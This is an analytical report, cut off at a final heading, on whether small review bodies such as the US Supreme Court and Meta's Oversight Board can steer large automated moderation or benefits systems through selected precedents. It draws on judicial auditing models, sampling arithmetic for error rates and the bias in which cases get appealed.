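# Can a small review body steer a large automated decision system through selected precedents?

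## Review bodies, precedents and what it means to steer

A review body is a small panel outside a decision system that re-decides selected cases and gives reasons for its rulings. Supreme courts do this for the courts below them. Since 2020 the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, has done it for Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram and removes millions of posts from them. Both kinds of body review a very small share of cases. The usual defence is that a ruling sets a precedent that also settles later cases of the same kind, so a few dozen rulings a year can govern a large number of decisions that no reviewer sees.

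Courts have long worked this way, with lower-court judges reading the rulings and applying them. An automated decision system is software that makes or triggers very large numbers of decisions about people or content, with or without human reviewers. A ruling affects such a system only if the operator, the company or agency that owns and controls it, changes the software. Whether precedent still works under those conditions is partly an institutional question and partly an engineering one.

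### The Supreme Court

The Supreme Court of the United States has nine justices. It sits above the federal courts and, on questions of federal law, above the state courts too. For much of its history it had to hear many kinds of appeal. The Judiciary Act of 1925 let it choose most of its cases, and in 1988 Congress removed nearly all the mandatory appeals that remained. A party that loses in a lower court can now petition for a writ of certiorari, an order that calls the case up for review, and the Court grants the petition if four justices vote to hear the case. The Court therefore chooses almost all of its docket, the set of cases that a review body agrees to decide. The justices look mainly for legal questions on which lower courts disagree.

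In recent terms the Court has received about 4,000 petitions a year and heard argument in 60 or 70 cases, roughly one petition in sixty. It usually gives no reasons for denying a petition. A denial leaves the lower court's judgment standing and sets no precedent.

Such a small docket matters because every other American court must follow the Court's interpretations of federal statutes and the Constitution. While a major case is pending, the justices commonly hold petitions that raise the same question, and after the ruling they send many of those cases back for reconsideration. Otherwise, they depend on other judges to read the opinion and apply it. The federal courts of appeals alone take in around 40,000 cases a year, and the Court has no inspectors there. It normally learns that a lower court ignored a ruling only if the losing side petitions.

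### Meta's Oversight Board

The idea for the Board dates from 2018. Facebook (now Meta) faced anger over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which millions of users' personal details leaked without their consent, and over hate speech on the platform during the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. According to Lawfare, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg suggested "some sort of structure, almost like a Supreme Court" that April, and in November he announced concrete plans. A charter followed in 2019. The Board took its first cases in late 2020 and, according to its *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, began issuing decisions in January 2021.

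Meta funds the Board through a trust and cannot take back what it has paid in. The trust owns a company that pays the members and employs the staff. The Oversight Board put the first two contributions at $130 million and $150 million. In 2024 Meta pledged at least $30 million a year for three more years, according to *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026). Meta appoints the trustees, who can remove a Board member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content.

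All this protects the members from punishment for rulings they have already made, but it does much less to secure the next budget. In the spring of 2026, Platformer reported in *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the Board's money significantly that year and had told members it might stop paying after 2028. In May, the Board's co-chair Paolo Carozza announced new money in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* to keep the Board running through 2028.

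A case usually starts when a user whose post Meta removed, or who reported a post that Meta left up, appeals to the Oversight Board after exhausting Meta's own appeals. Meta can also refer cases. A committee of Board members selects cases by majority vote. Under its charter (2023), the Board should favour cases with the "greatest potential to guide future decisions and policies". A panel of five, including at least one member from the region the post mainly affects, then decides whether the post stays up, and the full Board sees the draft decision before publication. The Board's bylaws (2025) set a target of ninety days for a standard case and a limit of thirty for an urgent one.

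Users cannot appeal to the Board about private messages, anything on WhatsApp, Marketplace listings or spam, and the Board does not review removals that Meta makes to meet a legal obligation. It first ruled on the permanent disabling of accounts only in June 2026, in a decision that MLex covered in *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026).

The Board publishes a binding ruling on the post and non-binding recommendations on Meta's policies or systems. Meta must carry out the ruling within seven days unless doing so could break the law. It may decline the recommendations, but it must consider them and respond publicly within sixty days.

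Precedent is also narrower here than in an American court. Under the charter, earlier decisions are "highly persuasive" when a later panel of the Board faces similar facts, but this does not require Meta's reviewers or engineers to apply the same reasoning to the next similar post. Beyond the case itself, Meta must search for "identical content with parallel context" and treat what it finds the same way, if it judges that it has the technical and operational capacity. Facebook made a similar promise at the start, in *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), which let the Board ask for a decision to cover other copies of the same content and committed Facebook to comply as far as was feasible. For posts that are merely similar, the Oversight Board's bylaws commit Meta only to being "informed by" past decisions when it refines its policies.

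Carozza said in an interview for Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* that he has never liked the comparison with a court. He thinks it made the Board aloof, and slow to comment on anything outside a pending case. Kate Klonick, a law professor who chronicled the Board's creation, told the same outlet that the Board works more like a European inquisitorial body, canvassing values as widely as it can. The comparison with a court is still useful for showing that the Board has no tier of judges beneath it with a duty to follow its decisions.

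### How much the Board sees

The Board received almost 400,000 appeals in 2023 and issued 53 decisions, or one for roughly every 7,500 appeals, according to Social Media Today. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* lists 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions, or one for about every 8,600. (The Board says appeals rose by 33 per cent, which would put the 2023 total nearer 420,000 and the ratio nearer one in 7,900.) A petitioner's chances at the Supreme Court are more than a hundred times better than an appellant's chances at the Board.

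Thirty-one of the 65 were summary decisions, a short form for cases in which Meta changes its mind about a post after the Board has picked it but before the Board rules. The other 34 got standard or expedited review. That is one for every 16,400 appeals.

The Oversight Board published just over 200 decisions and made 317 recommendations in its first five years, by Platformer's count. The yearly number of decisions remains small, though it may be growing. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists 2026 cases with numbers up to at least 51.

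Appeals are in turn a small fraction of the decisions Meta's system makes. In December 2024 the company removed "millions of pieces of content every day", according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). In the third quarter of 2025, users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta removed less than 1 per cent of them and estimated that about one removal in ten was a mistake, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Accuracy was similar or slightly better in the first half of 2026, when around 91 per cent of removals on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

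These summaries mostly give shares and no exact daily total, so any comparison with the Board's output is rough. If Meta removes two million items a day, the least that "millions" can mean, and gets one in ten wrong, it makes 200,000 wrong removals a day. At that rate, it would make 200 wrong removals in about a minute and a half, while 200 decisions are five years' work for the Board. Meta has narrowed its enforcement since December 2024, so the true volume may now be lower, but even at half the volume, 200 wrong removals would take only about three minutes. If leaving a post up also counts as a decision (the Board does review such cases), the system makes more than two billion decisions a day.

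So the Board cannot do much good by deciding individual posts correctly, even with ten times the staff. Carozza more or less conceded this to Platformer. He said it had always been "a little bit of a fiction" that decisions on single posts mean very much in themselves, and that a case helps only if the Board ties it to a wider problem.

The arithmetic does not settle whether a small body can change the system as a whole, because one change to software can alter a great many outcomes at once. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug in the last quarter of 2025 more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period. If a review body could use a ruling to make an equally consequential change, the size of the system would increase the body's influence.

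### Correction, steering and symbolic oversight

In this report, a correction is a changed outcome in the reviewed case alone, such as a post going back up or benefit payments resuming. Steering is a change in the outcomes of parallel cases, where the change would not have happened without the ruling. A parallel case is one that the review body did not see but that its ruling, properly read, covers. Symbolic oversight is review that produces rulings, reports or legitimacy but no steering.

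Under this definition, a review body steers a system only if its rulings change the system's outcomes. If an operator rewrites its published rules after a ruling but its software keeps removing the same posts, the ruling has not steered the system. The definition also requires comparing outcomes with what would have happened without the ruling, which nobody can observe directly.

"Symbolic" may be too harsh a word for some of what it covers. A body counts as symbolic if parallel cases come out as they did before, even if it corrects every case it takes and explains rules that used to be obscure. Klonick told Platformer that the Board's one huge benefit has been to give civil society groups a direct and public way to reach the company, where previously they had to know somebody at Facebook. That access is valuable, but it isn't steering, because a body could provide it for years without changing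 any decision outside its docket.

Three invented cases test the definitions. In the first, a benefits agency uses software that stops payments to anyone who misses a form. A woman misses hers because she is in hospital. A review panel rules that a hospital stay is a good excuse and orders the agency to pay her, which it does within the week. Nobody changes the software, and it stops payments to four hundred other hospital patients that month. The panel has achieved a correction. If all its rulings end this way, it is a symbolic overseer of the system, even if its reasoning is good and the agency obeys every order.

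Suppose a video platform has decided to stop removing news footage of armed groups, and its engineers have scheduled the change for 1 March. On 10 February the platform's review body, which doesn't know about the plan, overturns the removal of one such clip. The removals stop on 1 March as scheduled. Anyone who compares January with April will see a ruling followed by thousands of changed outcomes, but the ruling was a correction that caused only the return of the one clip, and its timing was a coincidence.

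Small changes to the story alter the verdict. If the ruling had led the company to bring the date forward to 15 February, it would have steered the platform for two weeks. If it had stopped nervous managers from cancelling the plan, it would have steered the platform for as long as the new policy lasted. The operator holds the records that would show which version happened, and it has reasons to slant its account either way, since crediting the ruling makes it look responsive and crediting its own planning makes it look far-sighted.

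In the last case, a ruling loses its effect over time. A photo site's software removes pictures of nude statues, and the review body decides that statues do not break the rule on nudity. The engineers adjust the classifier, the trained model that scores how likely each picture is to break a rule, and 10,000 pictures a day that would have been removed now stay up. After thirty days the company replaces the classifier with a newer one, trained on examples that predate the ruling, and the removals start again. Nobody chose to defy the review body, and possibly nobody at the company has noticed that the removals resumed.

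This ruling did steer the system, keeping some 300,000 pictures up before it stopped having any effect. Since the definition does not require permanence, a claim of steering needs dates, because accurate checks would find success in the second week and failure in the tenth. Meta plans replacements of this kind, having said in its report for the third quarter of 2025 that it would move content enforcement to more advanced AI models over the next few years.

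The Board usually issues recommendations together with a ruling, which makes it harder to tell what the precedent itself caused. Suppose a panel restores one post and also advises Meta to change its policy, and Meta takes the advice. Outcomes then change across the platform, and in a loose sense they would not have changed without the case. But the precedent did not cause the change. Meta accepted advice that it was free to refuse, and it might have accepted the same advice from a consultant's report. Evidence that the Board's recommendations changed the platform is therefore evidence of the Board's influence, but it supports the claim about precedents only where the ruling itself helped cause the change.

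### The argument in five premises

The claim that a small review body can steer a large automated system through selected precedents breaks down into five premises:

1. Selection. The review body sees cases that stand for many others.
2. Reach. Its ruling settles those other cases as well as the one in front of it.
3. Transmission. Engineers can put the ruling into the system, so that it alters what the software outputs.
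4. Compliance. The operator does put it there, and applies it to parallel cases even when it could avoid doing so.
5. Verification. Someone can check whether outcomes in the parallel cases have changed.

The statue pictures show how each of the first four can fail. The picture that reached the review body may have been a rare error, the kind the software makes once a year, with no parallel cases to change. The panel may have written its opinion so closely around one museum and one sculpture that the next statue raises a new question. The engineers may be unable to get the classifier to tell marble from skin. Or they may be able to, but the company decides against the fix because it would let some real nudity through. In each case the museum gets its picture back but the other statues keep disappearing, so only correction remains.

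Steering needs all four premises to hold at once, so a review body that does well on three and badly on the fourth will steer very little. If each premise held for 80 per cent of rulings, independently of the others, all four would hold together for about 41 per cent (0.8 to the fourth power). Independence is a simplification, because an operator that wants to comply will probably also spend more on the engineering, and a panel that chooses a typical case will find it easier to write a ruling that covers others.

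Verification is different, because steering can happen without it. Thousands of statues might stay up, but outsiders could not tell this apart from a ruling that the operator obeyed once and then ignored, or one that was lost in a software update. While deciding a case, the Oversight Board can ask Meta for similar content, but its bylaws let Meta decline if Meta determines that the panel does not reasonably need the content or that supplying it is not technically feasible. Appeals are a poor substitute for that content, since complaints about statues could fall either because the software had stopped removing them or because museums had given up appealing.

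## Choosing cases to deter disobedience

A lower court that dislikes a precedent can often ignore it, because the higher court hears few cases and will probably never review the decision. A review body that hears few cases might still get lower courts to follow its rulings in the cases it does not take, if they fear review enough. Tax authorities rely on a similar effect when they audit a small share of returns.

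Cameron, Segal and Songer's *Strategic Auditing in a Political Hierarchy* (2000) turned this idea into a mathematical model of how the Supreme Court chooses cases. The model gives the audit probability (the chance that the review body will review a given decision) at which a lower court that wants to disobey will obey instead.

### The auditing model

The model has one higher court and one lower court, and every case is about whether to admit evidence from a police search. A single number measures how intrusive the search was. Each court has a cut-point on that scale and thinks the evidence should be excluded if the search is above it and admitted otherwise.

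Suppose the lower court is more liberal, with a cut-point of 0, while the higher court's is 1. Both courts would admit evidence from any search that scores below 0 and exclude it at 1 or above. They disagree only about searches in between, where the lower court wants to exclude the evidence but the higher court's doctrine requires admitting it. Disobedience in this model means excluding the evidence in one of those cases.

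The higher court has trouble spotting disobedience because it cannot see all the facts. Anyone can find out whether the police searched a home or a car and whether they had a warrant. Judging whether they had probable cause, meaning good enough grounds for the search, takes a careful reading of the evidence and testimony. The lower court has done that reading, so it knows the case's full score. The higher court knows only the public part of the score, the probabilities for the hidden part, and what the lower court decided.

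The higher court can then leave the decision alone, or it can review the case, learn the hidden facts, and affirm or reverse. Each court loses 1 point whenever a case ends in what it considers the wrong result. The higher court also loses k points when it reviews a case, which stand for the justices' time and the other cases they could have heard. The lower court loses a further ε (epsilon) points if the higher court reverses it. Higher courts cannot sack judges or cut their pay, so ε has to come from professional embarrassment. Supreme Court clerks have talked of the need to "slap the wrist" of a lower-court judge.

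If the liberal lower court admits the evidence, the higher court has no reason to review the decision. The lower court excludes evidence more readily than the higher court does, so the higher court would also admit anything the lower court admits, and review would use resources (k) without changing the outcome. Cameron and colleagues compare this to Richard Nixon's visit to China, which was persuasive because Nixon was a known anti-communist. The higher court should therefore review only decisions that match the lower court's known leaning, which are exclusions in this case. An exclusion might be an honest response to a terrible search, or the lower court might be applying its own cut-point.

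Now take a search in the disputed range, and let p be the chance that the higher court reviews an exclusion. If the lower court obeys and admits the evidence, it loses 1 point for certain. If it disobeys, it loses nothing when no review comes and 1 + ε when one does, an average loss of p(1 + ε). The two options are equally bad when p(1 + ε) = 1, which gives

p = 1/(1 + ε).

At any higher audit probability the lower court obeys, and at any lower one it does as it likes.

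If the higher court reviewed every exclusion, the lower court would always obey and the reviews would find nothing to correct, but without any reviews the lower court would always disobey. In the model's equilibrium, both courts therefore act partly at random. The higher court reviews exclusions at the rate p, and the lower court disobeys just often enough that the probability of an exclusion being disobedient equals k, the point at which a review is just worth the resources it takes. When reviews take fewer resources, a smaller share of exclusions is disobedient, while the review rate p depends only on how much judges mind reversal.

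In the paper's worked example, k and ε are both 1/2, and the hidden part of the score follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The formula gives p = 1/1.5, or 2/3. Take 100 searches that truly fall in the disputed range and whose public facts score 0.2. The lower court obeys in about 42 of them and disobeys in the other 58. The higher court reviews two-thirds of those 58, about 39 cases, and reverses every one it reviews, while the other 19 rulings stand. The 39 reversals are corrections, but the 42 obedient rulings are closer to steering, because the lower court applied a doctrine it disliked in cases that no justice reviewed. To get that obedience, the higher court had to review two-thirds of the suspicious rulings.

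The higher court reviews no cases whose public facts score about 0.69 or more. A search that looks this bad from the public facts probably was bad. Even if the lower court excluded the evidence in every disputed case, at most half its exclusions would be disobedient, so review would not be worth its cost of 1/2. The higher court therefore knowingly lets the lower court follow its own cut-point in these cases, and the lower court can do so safely.

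### How much a reversal must hurt

Solving the formula for ε gives how much judges must mind reversal for an audit rate p to deter them: ε = 1/p − 1. Here ε is measured in multiples of the loss from one wrongly decided case.

| Audit probability for a suspicious decision | ε needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 2 in 3 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 |

If a judge's decisions each have a 1 in 100 chance of review, the threat of reversal deters disobedience only if the judge dreads one reversal as much as getting 99 cases wrong. If the chance is one in a million, the judge must dread it as much as getting about a million cases wrong, and it is implausible that anyone's professional pride is that strong.

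The probability in the formula applies only to suspicious decisions, so a court that can identify them needs far fewer reviews than one that spreads its reviews evenly over all cases. About 40,000 cases reach the federal courts of appeals each year, and the Supreme Court reviews about 65. If it spread those reviews evenly, it would review one appeal in every 615, and ε would have to be 614. If only 400 of the appeals produced suspicious rulings and the Court took all its cases from those 400, it would review 16 per cent of them, and an ε of about 5 would be enough.

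Targeting helps the Oversight Board much less. By a rough estimate, Meta makes 200,000 wrongful removals a day, or 73 million a year. Even if all 65 of the Board's 2024 decisions had each dealt with a wrongful removal, the Board would have reviewed about one in 1.1 million.

### The test on search-and-seizure cases

To test the model, Cameron and colleagues drew a random sample of published search-and-seizure decisions by the federal courts of appeals between 1961 and 1990, taking up to 40 a year. The Supreme Court had reviewed only 18 of the more than 1,100 decisions in the sample, which was too few to analyse. They therefore added all the other search-and-seizure decisions from those courts that the Supreme Court had reviewed, and weighted the results to correct for the overrepresentation of reviewed cases.

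They then narrowed the analysis to January 1972 through September 1986, when Warren Burger was chief justice and the Court was steadily conservative on criminal justice. This left 273 usable cases in which the losing side had asked the Supreme Court for review. They scored each search on its public facts: searching a home raised the score, and having a warrant lowered it. They estimated each lower-court judge's leaning from facts such as which president appointed the judge and whether the judge had been a prosecutor.

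The main prediction held up well. When the lower court had admitted the evidence, the chance of review was close to zero, rising to about 15 per cent only for the most intrusive searches. When a liberal judge wrote an opinion excluding it, the chance was about 50 per cent however intrusive the search. When a more conservative judge wrote the opinion, the chance was the same for milder searches but fell to about 18 per cent for more intrusive ones. The Burger Court granted about 7 per cent of all search-and-seizure petitions, so it was clearly focusing on one kind of ruling.

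The exact figures are less certain. The drop from 50 to 18 per cent is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and the standard error on the 50 per cent figure gives a range of about 23 to 77 per cent. Taken at face value, a review rate of one half implies an ε of about 1, meaning that judges mind a reversal about as much as a wrong result. But the 50 per cent covers only cases in which the prosecution petitioned. Cases without a petition are not reviewed, so the overall chance of review is lower, and the true ε would have to be higher for the threat to work.

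The test supports the view that the justices choose cases as an auditor would. A bigger limitation is that it doesn't measure whether lower-court judges obey because of this. *Fear of Reversal as an Explanation of Lower Court Compliance* found that fear of reversal plays no major part in their obedience.

### Which courts get audited

Later work on other courts and periods mostly supports the finding that reviewers target their audits. In *Consider the Source (and the Message)*, Black and Owens (2012) studied a random sample of 358 petitions from 1986 to 1993, under the next chief justice, William Rehnquist. When justices disliked a ruling's ideological direction, they were most likely to review it if they also disliked the leanings of the panel that made it, and more willing to let it stand if the panel's judges were ideological allies.

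Lindquist, Haire and Songer (2007), in *Supreme Court Auditing of the US Courts of Appeals*, studied whole circuits (the regional courts of appeals) rather than single rulings. They found that the Supreme Court directs its attention according to its dealings with each circuit in recent terms, how often the circuit's own judges dissent and reverse, and how far the circuit's goals conflict with the Court's. A court of appeals can also rehear a decision by one of its three-judge panels with all its judges sitting. According to Kastellec (2017), in *The Judicial Hierarchy*, three separate studies found strong support for the auditing model in these rehearings.

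Lax (2003) showed, using a model in *Certiorari and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, that even a court free to choose its cases can get only limited obedience this way. He also found that the Supreme Court's rule of four, which lets four justices take a case, helps the majority by making lower courts more obedient, though people usually see it as a protection for the minority. This is probably because the four justices who care most about a breach will take cases that their colleagues would have declined. Justices can gain further obedience by concealing their preferences, since a lower court that cannot tell how strict they are has reason to be careful. The Oversight Board's selection committee chooses cases by majority vote. If Lax's result carries over, letting a minority of the committee choose some cases would make the Board a stronger deterrent.

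Under the rule of four, though, justices sometimes vote against hearing a case they think the lower court got badly wrong, because they expect to be outvoted on the decision, according to *A Rule of Four, Five, or Three*. A lower court therefore risks little by disobeying in a direction most of the justices like.

Targeted auditing also leaves most decisions unaudited. Epps and Ortman (2018), in *The Lottery Docket*, argue that when a court of appeals decides a case with no wider legal importance, it knows the Supreme Court will almost certainly not review it. They suspect that the vast majority of cases are of this kind. They propose requiring the Court to hear perhaps 20 to 40 cases a year drawn at random from the final judgments of the courts of appeals, so that every decision has some chance of review.

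The lottery would be a weak deterrent. Drawing 40 of around 40,000 cases gives each case about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being chosen, which requires an ε of 999. Epps and Ortman also want the lottery so that the justices would learn about ordinary cases, and that seems to me the better argument for it.

### Writing opinions to escape review

A lower court that wants to disobey can also make its decisions harder to audit. *Gaming Certiorari* (Nielson and Stancil, 2022) describes how judges can "cert-proof" an opinion by making it harder for the justices to take on. Its examples include cursory analysis, reasoning tied closely to the facts of the case, and alternative holdings, where the court gives a second ground for its decision that would survive if the justices rejected the first.

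In the auditing model, all of these raise k, and even a small increase has a large effect. If k rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in the worked example, review stops at about 0.33 instead of 0.69, so the lower court gains a wide new band of cases in which it can do as it likes. Below 0.33 the audit rate is still 2/3, but 60 per cent of the suspicious rulings are disobedient, up from 50 per cent.

Trial judges can also describe the facts in a way that makes their preferred result follow from the precedent. This works because appeal courts generally accept a trial judge's findings of fact and check only the law. Kastellec points to evidence that federal trial judges do this in sentencing, especially when their views differ from those of the court above. He also describes a model by Carrubba and Clark in which the lower court avoids review by offering a legal rule closer to the one the higher court wants,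 while keeping its own preferred result in the case.

None of this proves that evasion is common. Judges have good reasons to write short opinions and stick to the facts, and an outsider can rarely tell an evasive opinion from a modest one. Nielson and Stancil accept that the techniques have benefits, and they offer no perfect solution.

### Cheap reversals and their side effects

If full review costs too much, the higher court could reverse suspicious decisions without it. The Supreme Court sometimes does this through summary reversal, in which it overturns a ruling on the strength of the petition papers, with no full briefing or oral argument. (The Oversight Board's summary decisions are different, because there Meta has already changed its mind.)

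*Reviewing fast or slow* (Hirsch, Kastellec and Taboni, 2025) added this option to the auditing model. In this version, the higher court can reverse a decision without using any resources, but then it never learns the hidden facts. It also doesn't know whether the lower court shares its views.

Summary reversal makes a hostile lower court more obedient, but it also distorts the behaviour of a friendly one. Suppose a conservative higher court expects most searches to be lawful, and a lower court shares its views. The lower court gets a case with facts so bad that both courts would want the evidence excluded, but the higher court can't see those facts without reviewing the case. It would find an exclusion suspicious and might reverse it without review, so the lower court admits the evidence to avoid reversal. Hirsch and colleagues call this pandering. When it occurs, the Nixon-to-China rule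 no longer holds, because a decision against the lower court's leaning may be a mistake made for fear of reversal.

Making reversal more painful does not reliably help. A higher ε restrains the hostile court but also makes the friendly one more fearful, and in one of the paper's examples pandering rises and then falls as ε increases. The power of summary reversal can even leave the higher court worse off, particularly when full review takes little effort. When full review takes enough effort, the power is worth having despite the pandering. This is likely to be the case for a panel overseeing millions of decisions.

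### From judges to software

All these models assume a lower court that anticipates reversal and dislikes it, but a content classifier does neither. If a panel reverses a removal, the classifier doesn't change, so an identical picture will get the same score and exceed the removal threshold again. With ε at zero, the formula gives p = 1, which means reviewing every decision, but even that would only correct the classifier's mistakes one at a time.

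Engineers can create a substitute for ε by training a model with a penalty for each decision that a reviewer reversed. But they choose the size of the penalty, and a few dozen rulings will have very little effect among millions of training examples unless someone gives them extra weight. Deterrence therefore has to work on the operator, which in practice means the managers who set the thresholds and the engineering budget.

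The operator makes one choice that covers a great many cases, which changes the calculation. Suppose the photo site's software removes 10,000 pictures of statues a day, or 3.65 million a year, after its review body has ruled that statues are allowed. Suppose also that fixing the software would cost the company $1 million a year, including the engineers' work and the harm from real nudity that would slip through. Ignoring the ruling then saves the company about 27 cents a picture. If the review body takes one in a million of these removals, it will reverse an average of 3.65 a year, and obeying becomes cheaper once each reversal costs the company more than about $274,000.

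That penalty is still about a million times the stake in a single case, as the formula requires. But the stake is so small that a regulator could impose a penalty of that size, or a week of bad press could cost the company as much. In this respect, a company may be easier to deter than a judge, who cares about the result in each case.

The calculation assumes that the review body keeps taking cases about statues, but a small body has good reasons not to. The Oversight Board's charter favours cases that can guide future decisions, and a fourth ruling on statues would add no new guidance. Once a panel has settled a question, it probably becomes less likely to take another case of the same kind, just when the operator is deciding whether to obey. The Supreme Court faces the same conflict between making new rules and enforcing old ones, and Cameron and colleagues say that their model covers only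 enforcement.

The cost of a reversal to Meta is hard to quantify, but the direct cost looks low. Restoring a post costs almost nothing, replying to recommendations takes some staff time, and the Board cannot impose fines. A published ruling against Meta can embarrass it, though it can also serve as evidence that the company submits to independent oversight. The ruling creates no legal liability in itself, although a regulator or a claimant's lawyer might use its findings. A public agency that loses in court can be much worse off, since it may owe back payments and its officials can face contempt proceedings if they refuse to comply.

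Meta may have reversed itself in the Board's 31 summary decisions of 2024 to avoid full rulings against it, which would suggest that ε is above zero. Or perhaps its staff saw an obvious mistake when they looked again. Either way, each early reversal affected only one post. Meta also decides whether to renew the Board's funding after 2028, which gives it leverage that no lower court has over the Supreme Court.

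An operator can also make review harder. An automated removal with a one-line notice gives reviewers very little to examine, and the company holds the facts that would reveal disobedience (the threshold, the test results, the number of similar removals). Meta, for example, can refuse some of the Board's requests for information.

Finally, the auditing model treats every wrong decision as deliberate. Kastellec contrasts it with another family of models, in which all the judges want the same results and errors are honest mistakes. Automated systems make many such mistakes. Meta estimates that about one removal in ten is wrong. Many of these errors are unintended, and the threat of review can reduce them only by pushing Meta to spend more on accuracy. A platform known for removing too much will also leave up some posts that break its rules because its classifier missed them, and a review body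 that followed the Nixon-to-China rule would never look at those posts.

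## Choosing cases to find errors

A review body can also choose cases to find mistakes, and which cases it needs depends on its aim. It needs a random sample to estimate how often the system errs. Discovering unknown kinds of error usually starts with a complaint or a hunch that something is odd. To announce a general rule, the body wants a case with clear facts that directly raise the question, which American lawyers call a good vehicle.

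### Estimating an error rate

Suppose a reviewer draws n decisions at random and finds no errors. If the system's true error rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound, the highest error rate still plausible after a sample with no errors. For samples of about 30 or more, this bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

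The Oversight Board issued 53 decisions in 2023. If it had reviewed 53 random decisions and found every one correct, the error rate could still have been as high as about 5.7 per cent (3/53). Lowering that upper limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 random cases with no errors. A sample of that size is almost equally informative whether the system makes a million decisions or a billion. A small body could therefore estimate an error rate if it did thousands of quick reviews instead of dozens of slow ones.

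A small sample also gives an imprecise estimate of the error rate, even when it contains errors. Meta estimates that about one removal in ten is wrong, so 53 random removals would contain about five mistakes. That result would show only that the true rate was probably between 4 and 20 per cent. Estimating the rate to within one percentage point would take about 3,500 cases.

The same formula gives the chance of catching a particular fault at least once:

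| Share of decisions with the fault | Chance that 53 random cases include one | Random cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.6% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 41% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | about 300,000 |

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) applies this arithmetic to spot checks on whether people understand the research AI does for them. If a quarter of the work would fail a check, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one failure. Under the proposal, auditors would have wide discretion over what to check, but some audits would be random, or spread across departments by a fixed scheme, because otherwise nobody could track trends.

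### What hand-picked cases can show

Nobody can work out a system's overall error rate from cases chosen for importance, however many there are. In 31 of the Board's 65 decisions in 2024, Meta had already admitted its mistake, so at least 48 per cent of the Meta decisions the Board reviewed were wrong. That is nearly five times Meta's own estimate of the error rate for removals. Both figures could be accurate, because the Board looks for decisions that seem wrong.

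A committee choosing 53 cases from half a million appeals could fill every place with a clear mistake, whether the platform got 1 per cent or 20 per cent of its removals wrong. The committee's record would look the same at either error rate.

Hand-picking cases is much better than random sampling at finding rare faults. Suppose a fault affects one removal in 100,000, perhaps because the software misreads a word in one dialect. If Meta removes two million items a day, the fault causes 20 wrongful removals a day, or 7,300 a year. A random sample of 53 removals would almost certainly miss it, but one well-argued appeal could reveal it.

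Finding an error is more useful when software made it than when a human moderator did, since the moderator may just have been tired. Engineers can rerun the software on the same post, changing one detail at a time, until they know what triggered the removal, and then search for other posts with the same trigger. This requires the operator's agreement.

A review body that wants a case for setting a general rule will choose different cases again. The Oversight Board's bylaws direct Meta to refer cases that are "significant and difficult", where difficult means that there are strong arguments both for removing the post and for leaving it up. Such a case suits a general rule because the answer was unclear beforehand. An obvious mistake is less suitable, since everyone already agrees on the rule, but it is often the best sign that software is broken.

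A 2025 summary decision by the Oversight Board covered two users' separate appeals against the removal of posts reporting a Kenyan minister's remarks about protesters. Meta restored both posts after the Board raised them. The case has little legal interest, but two similar mistakes are a good reason to look for others.

### Errors that never reach an appeal

Appeals let a review body find errors without searching for them, but they are a skewed sample. People appeal only if they know about a decision, object to it and think contesting it is worth the trouble. A user who gets no notice of a decision cannot appeal it, and a benefits claimant may assume that a wrongful refusal is correct.

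Far more appeals come from some regions than from others. In 2024, 33 per cent of appeals to the Oversight Board came from the United States and Canada, 25 per cent from Europe, 7 per cent from Central and South Asia, which includes India, and 3 per cent from Sub-Saharan Africa. Different numbers of users and different error rates may explain part of the gap, but appeals alone cannot show how much. If Meta wrongly removed 1,000 posts in each of two countries, and 10 per cent of affected users appealed in one country but 1 per cent in the other, the first country would seem to have ten times as many errors.

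Wrongly permitted content is even harder to find, because the person who posted it has no reason to complain and someone else has to. But many people never report harmful content, and some look for it, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* by Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026). At Pinterest, the image-sharing platform where they work, the measured share of views going to forbidden content correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

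A benefits agency has the same blind spot. Suppose its software wrongly refuses 50 people and wrongly pays another 50. Ten people appeal their wrongful refusals, and nobody appeals a wrongful payment. The review panel therefore sees only wrongful refusals, and every ruling pushes the agency to pay more readily. Even if each ruling is correct, the agency could respond by loosening its software until it wrongly pays 80 people.

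Appeals do give a minimum error rate. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, point out that when an appeal succeeds, the platform has conceded that the removal was wrong. If a platform makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them on appeal, at least 4.7 per cent of its removals were wrong, regardless of who appealed. The platform would therefore have broken a promise to keep its error rate at or below 3 per cent.

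Some reversals may not be admissions of error, since a platform might restore a post out of goodwill or because the user supplied new evidence. In this example, the conclusion would fail only if more than 36 per cent of the reversals were made for such reasons.

A low count of reversals, on the other hand, doesn't show that the system makes few errors. Agarwal and colleagues note that a platform could lower its count by granting fewer appeals. The count will also be low if the staff who hear appeals make the same mistakes as the software in applying the policy. The method gives less protection to groups that appeal less, and it requires the platform's full record of internal appeals. At two million removals a day, Meta removes 730 million items a year. Even if all 65 of the Oversight Board's decisions in a year overturned removals, they would prove only that at least one removal in about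 11 million was wrong.

### How the Oversight Board picks its cases

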